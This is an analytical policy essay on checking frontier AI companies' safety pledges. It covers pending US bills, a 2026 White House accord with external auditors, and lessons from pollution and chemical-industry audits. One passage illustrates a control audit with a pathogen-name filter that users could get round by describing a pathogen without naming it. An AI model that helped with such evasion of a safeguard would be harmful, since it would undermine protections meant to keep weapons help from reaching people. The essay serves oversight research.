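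By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law requiring safety reviews of advanced models, but it had several proposals. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a bipartisan draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft in September would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). In October, Senator Maria Cantwell released regulatory principles that included a federal role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

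Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. Hashim argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) that the leaked text was much weaker than Obernolte and Trahan's bill, and might make it even harder legally to stop the release of a dangerous model.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that three stronger proposals were under consideration by 4 December. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

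| Bill | Sponsors | Who would evaluate models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Models must meet government safety standards before internal or external use |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Schiff | Independent verification organisations | A company needs approval before it can release an advanced model |
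| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Representative Trahan | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act would go furthest towards supplying what the 2023 pledges lacked. Its sponsors outlined the bill in November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). The draft would provide a standard, expert staff with access to models, and a serious consequence for failure. Evaluators based inside a company might also see how it runs its own tests. The final text would determine whether they could demand old test logs or inspect how the company stores its model weights.

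All three bills would apply to new models. Testing a model in 2028 will not show who tested a different one in 2024, so the bills could make the pledges largely unnecessary without revealing whether companies had kept them.

Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service, a month before the current Congress ends. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. Hashim and colleagues point out that most of the SAFE AI Act would not apply until 18 months after it became law, although the commerce secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately. Even if the new Congress passed it in January 2027, most of its requirements would not begin until mid-2028, five years after the first companies made their pledges.

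## Would independent audits make such promises checkable?

While Congress considers those bills, six companies have promised to bring in outside auditors. The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with President Trump at the White House on 29 September 2026. The 2023 pledges did not provide for an auditor, so the 2026 accord is a good test of how much difference one would make.

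### What the companies agreed to in 2026

The accord takes up two pages, one of them for signatures, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It has four points, or "layers", which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length:

1. The company runs internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The controls cover "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats" and should stop models from hacking into systems.
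2. An internal team ensures that these controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved in the first three layers, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

Large companies check their financial accounts in much the same way. Managers run the controls, an internal team tests them, an outside firm audits them, and a committee of directors reads the results. But US law requires listed companies to have their accounts audited, and a public regulator inspects the auditors.

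The accord has no such backing and creates no new regulatory requirements, though the signatories accepted that governments might eventually turn the four layers into law, according to Mascellino. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves. Görgen (2026) points out in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that no public authority receives reports under the accord or can impose sanctions. A signatory that never hired an auditor would break its word but face no penalty unless an authority could use some other law against it.

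Only five of the 16 companies that signed the 2023 pledges have signed the accord. Amazon, Apple and Microsoft are among the 11 that have not. The accord's sixth signatory, xAI, never made the 2023 pledges.

For two months the accord had no deadlines. On 3 December officials from the administration's AI task force met the companies and set some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

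- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and "aim" to hold a meeting of its independent board committee to review compliance.

These dates are an improvement on 2023, when the White House set none. On 1 January anyone can ask each company which auditor it has hired, and a refusal to answer would be informative. But Stan notes that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, so a company could meet every date before an auditor had examined anything.

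The order of the dates is also odd, because companies are to hire their auditors a month before they have to settle the standards that the auditors will presumably use. The board committees are due to meet by the deadline for those standards, so some directors may review compliance with rules that are only days old and that no outsider has tested. A second meeting in the summer could be much more useful, but the companies have not committed to a date for one.

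### How the accord compares with the 2023 pledges

The accord meets some of the four requirements for checking a promise better than the 2023 pledges did.

| Requirement | 2023 pledges | 2026 accord, with the December dates |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Undefined terms such as "robust" | Each company is to adopt its own minimum standards |
| Access to evidence | None promised | Companies will work with an outside auditor or evaluator, but the four layers do not specify what it may see |
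| Expertise | Outside experts for red-teaming, but nobody to check compliance | The company picks an auditor; the accord sets no qualifications |
| Consequence for withholding evidence | None | None from outside; the auditor can complain to the board committee |

The biggest benefit of independent audits is that someone outside the company will be responsible for checking whether it keeps its promises, which was nobody's job in 2023. An auditor who asks for test logs and receives none can at least tell the directors, who can demand an explanation.

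But under the accord, that auditor assesses only whether controls are "operating as intended", not whether they are adequate. Suppose a company builds a filter to block requests that name any of 50 dangerous pathogens. If an auditor tries all 50 names and the filter blocks every one, the control passes. It would pass even if users could get the same help by describing a pathogen without naming it, because the company never intended the filter to catch that.

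Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing more broadly. Their auditors would use secure access to unpublished company information to verify the company's claims and to evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. An auditor of the pathogen filter would need to do that evaluation. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House described the auditor's job more broadly in December, saying that companies had agreed to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". That could mean a full evaluation or only the check on controls in the original text, and the companies can choose the easier reading.

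The accord also leaves out most of what companies promised in 2023. Its four layers do not mention securing model weights, insider threats, bug bounties, bias or public reports. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which overlaps with the information-sharing pledge. The overlap on red-teaming is partial, since a company could monitor its models for biological risks without bringing in outside experts to attack them. Even after an excellent audit under the accord, the public could therefore know no more about who can copy a company's weights.

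### What makes an audit informative

An audit is informative only if a careless company would get a worse report than a careful one. If both would get the same clean report, readers can't use it to tell them apart, even if every sentence in it is true.

An auditor first needs a standard that the company cannot adjust to fit its own practice. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. A strict company might write 40 demanding rules and break two of them, while a lax one writes five easy rules and follows them all. A reader comparing the two audit reports would then wrongly trust the lax company more.

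The auditor also needs access to internal records and must be the one who chooses which to examine. If a company hands over the logs of its three best-run red-teaming exercises, the auditor can confirm only that those three went well. An auditor who picks three releases from a complete list has a chance of finding one that the company didn't red-team. The accord allows an "auditor or evaluator", and evaluators usually test the model itself, so a company could satisfy the wording by hiring a firm that never examines its records.

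The value of an audit also depends on who hires and fires the auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this part of the accord a critical gap because it does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. One might hire a firm that helped to design the controls it is now judging. Another might agree with its auditor on a scope so narrow that it excludes the major risks, and customers could still mistake the favourable report for an endorsement of the whole system.

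Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments, so stricter rules on who may audit would probably bring the firm business. Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN also calls for rules for auditors in his Federal News Network commentary, *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026). He argues that a credible market protects the public and keeps careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. His concern is commercial as well as public-spirited. Established firms in many trades ask for licensing, and one effect is to keep competitors out.

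Their interest is a reason to look for other evidence, but it doesn't make them wrong. Some of Desai's proposals would also burden firms like Schellman, which would have to disclose their commercial relationships, explain their methods and accept independent reviews of their work. The risk of undercutting is also plausible, because a thorough audit takes more staff and time than a superficial one and is more likely to annoy the client.

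US financial regulation partly addresses this problem by making dismissals public. A listed company that changes its auditor must announce it within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements with the old one over accounting or the scope of the audit. The company can still dismiss an auditor that raises objections, but investors will know and can ask why. AI companies could adopt the same rule voluntarily at almost no cost.

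Finally, an audit makes a promise checkable only if someone outside the company reads the report. Under the accord, the auditor's findings go only to a committee of directors. This may well make companies safer, because directors can order fixes and some will not have heard about the problems from managers. But it doesn't let the public or a government find out whether a company kept its promise.

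Publishing an audit's full findings would be reckless where they describe weaknesses that nobody has fixed yet. Accountants already avoid this problem in SOC 2 examinations, which assess how well a service company protects its customers' data. The detailed report goes only to customers and others with a good reason to see it, and the company can have a short version, called SOC 3, written for the public. An AI auditor could likewise publish a page or two stating which standard it used, what it examined, what it left out and what it concluded. Desai notes that the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants has joined with a certification body, AIUC, to offer SOC 2 examinations together with quarterly technical tests of AI agents.

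Auditors' work also needs checking. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates the auditors of US-listed companies, found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits it reviewed in its 2023 inspections, meaning that the auditor had signed an opinion without enough evidence to support it. The share across all audits is presumably lower, because the board chooses many of the audits it reviews because they look risky. These deficiencies occurred in a mature profession with detailed standards, exams and legal liability. AI auditors have much less of all of these, and nobody is due to inspect their work under the accord.

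### An experiment with pollution auditors

Economists have tested what happens when companies no longer choose and pay their own auditors. The Indian state of Gujarat required some industrial plants to have their pollution audited every year. Each plant hired its own auditor, which measured the plant's emissions and reported them to the state's pollution regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan described a trial of a different system in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

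The trial ran for two years and covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly chose about half to continue as before. For the others, they made several changes at once:

- they assigned auditors to plants at random;
- they paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund;
- they sent engineers to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements;
- in the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

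Under the old system, the audits were nearly worthless. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, a form of air pollution, when about 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. The new rules made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limits. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more honestly under the new ones. This suggests that the old system failed because of its incentives rather than a shortage of honest or competent people.

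The figures show how little a clean report can mean. Take 100 plants under the old rules. Auditors pass 93 of them, but only 41 are really within the limit. Even if every one of those 41 passed, the chance that a plant with a clean report deserved it was:

41 ÷ 93 ≈ 44%

Someone who knew nothing about a particular plant would have put the chance at 41%, so the clean report was worth about three percentage points. Now apply the 80% reduction to the 52 plants that passed wrongly. About ten would still pass, making 51 clean reports in total, and the chance becomes:

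41 ÷ 51 ≈ 80%

This illustration is rough because the 80% estimate covers several pollutants, not just particulates. But it shows that the rules for hiring and paying an auditor can matter more than whether an audit takes place.

Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters accounted for most of the reduction. They had a strong reason to act, since the regulator received the reports and could impose heavy penalties, including closing a plant.

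Much the same incentives apply to AI companies. Under the accord, each developer hires its own auditor, as the Gujarat plants did under the old system. With only six signatories, losing a single contract might cost a specialist firm a large share of its income, so auditors have a strong reason not to upset a client. But AI companies have more to lose than a small dye factory if the public learns that an audit was a sham, which may make them more careful about whom they hire.

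Audits of AI pledges would be harder to check than pollution audits. An engineer can hold a probe in a chimney and compare the reading with the auditor's. No instrument measures whether a company paid "significant attention" to biological risks, and two competent auditors could look at the same logs and disagree. Back-checks would work better on narrower facts, such as how many days outside testers had with a model, whether they tested the version the company released, and how many people could copy the weights.

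The penalties do not carry over at all. The trial shows that better audits reduce pollution where a regulator reads the reports and can act on them, but not that they would do so where only the company's board sees the reports. The trial also changed several rules at once, so a government or industry body that copied only the random assignment could not count on the same results.

### The chemical industry's voluntary programme

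The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is closer to the accord than the legal duty on Gujarat's plants, because companies designed the programme themselves. The industry had a terrible reputation after the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands of people. By the end of the decade, the main US trade association required its members to follow principles and codes on health, safety and the environment. In its early years the programme had no outside audits and no explicit sanctions for members that ignored the codes.

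Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care program worked in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used data from 1987 to 1996 on about 3,600 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms, and compared each facility's toxic emissions with what they would expect from its size and industry. Firms that polluted more for their size were more likely to join. After joining, members did not improve faster than other firms, and there was some evidence that they improved more slowly. Joining may have protected a company's reputation whether or not it reduced its emissions.

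Later research by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) found a similar result for pollution. They studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, using statistical methods to account for existing differences between members and other firms. They estimated that the programme raised members' pollution, weighted by toxicity, by 15.9% compared with similar plants owned by non-members. But in a companion study published the same year, they estimated that it cut accidents at members' plants by 69%.

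One possible explanation is that an explosion harms a company's own workers and equipment, while pollution mostly harms its neighbours. Companies may keep voluntary promises better when breaking them would hurt the companies themselves. If so, AI companies will probably take more care over the security of their weights, which they would hate to lose, than over risks that fall mostly on other people, such as bias or help with weapons. This is a guess from one industry, and other differences between pollution and accidents could explain the results just as well.

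These studies cover the years before Responsible Care began to require outside certification in the mid-2000s, so their results are evidence about self-regulation without audits. The best comparison may be ISO 14001, a voluntary international standard for environmental management that requires certification by outside auditors. The American trade association accepts a version of it, with extra requirements, as one route to Responsible Care certification. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash (2005) analysed more than 3,000 US facilities and found that those with ISO 14001 certificates reduced their emissions more than those without, after allowing for their earlier records. ISO 14001 auditors do not publish their reports, and the standard's sanctions are weak. Modest outside checks may therefore help to reduce emissions, though a study of this kind cannot fully rule out that companies keener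 to cut emissions were more likely to seek certificates.

Companies and experts differ over how far to compare AI with chemicals, but researchers clearly have less data on AI. King and Lenox had emissions figures for both members and non-members of Responsible Care because a federal law had required plants to report their toxic releases since 1987. The plants compiled the figures themselves, so they were not perfect, but no comparable data exist on AI companies' testing or security. If the accord failed in the way that Responsible Care did, researchers might have no way to find out.

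### The case for letting companies regulate themselves

Juan Londoño (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, takes a more favourable view in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. Londoño describes the accord as a path towards a standard for self-regulation and "in many ways a positive step", but adds that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

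There are good reasons to start with voluntary audits. Developers know their own systems better than any official does, and they can revise an internal standard in an afternoon, while a detailed rule about testing can be out of date within months. The first auditors in any field also tend to do the job badly, and it may be better for them to learn before a law depends on their conclusions. If six companies hire six firms and each tries a different method, a future regulator would have experience to draw on when choosing one.

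This argument works only if outsiders can see what the six audits involved. If the companies keep the methods and results private, a regulator and the auditors of the other five would learn little from them. The evidence from chemicals also suggests that the lack of penalties matters more than supporters of self-regulation would like. Even so, a voluntary scheme can include nearly everything that made the Gujarat trial work, except the regulator's power to punish. Without any action by Congress, companies could pay into a common fund, accept an auditor drawn at random from an agreed list and let a second firm repeat some of the work.

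Audits would not solve the problem by themselves. In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues reviewed audit systems in finance, the environment and health, and concluded that audits alone were unlikely to make those who build and use algorithms accountable. In their view, much depends on the institutions around the auditor.

### How to write a promise that an auditor can check

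Even an ideal auditor would struggle to check the 2023 pledges, because few of them state what would count as keeping them. Wang and colleagues recommend that governments spell out commitments that are now too vague to assess. They also recommend that governments fit commitments to each company's role in the supply chain, so that a firm that builds software on someone else's model isn't promising to protect weights it doesn't hold. Finally, they recommend that companies publish evidence of what they have done, in a form that others can verify.

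The table applies the first and third of these to the pledges that have proved hardest to check. The numbers are only examples.

| Pledge | Wording in 2023 | A version that an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | "Significant attention" to five subjects | At least two outside teams each get 20 working days with the version due for release. The company keeps dated plans and results for five years. |
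| Weight security | An "appropriately secure environment" and a "robust" insider threat programme | The company reaches level 3 on RAND's scale by a stated date. An outside assessor checks every year, and looks for stray copies. |
| Information sharing | "Work toward" sharing information | The company tells a named agency within 72 hours about any event on a fixed list. The agency publishes how many reports it gets. |

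An auditor could check most of the items in the right-hand column with a calendar, a set of logs and some interviews. The second of Brundage and colleagues' four levels of audit would probably be enough, though the auditor would still have to use judgement about RAND's level 3.

A company can keep a precise promise without allowing useful testing. If it has promised 20 days of outside testing, it may provide exactly 20 days, with a slow connection and nobody available to answer questions, and an auditor who only counted days would have to conclude that it had kept the promise. Fixed targets also become outdated, because 20 days might be generous for one model and far too short for the next. It would be sensible to ask the auditor for both a finding on whether the company met the minimum and a separate published opinion on whether the testing was any good. The opinion would be hard to game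 but easy to dispute, so the finding would still be needed.

Some companies would refuse to sign anything so specific, which may be why neither White House document is that specific. But the six signatories of the accord already have to write internal standards by 31 January 2027, and they have agreed to meet regularly to discuss common standards. They could use those meetings to agree on a single minimum standard and publish it. Each company could also name its auditor, disclose any other work the auditor does for it, and let the auditor publish a short opinion. Outsiders could then catch a company breaking its promises, and its willingness to allow this may be the best available evidence that it intends to keep them.
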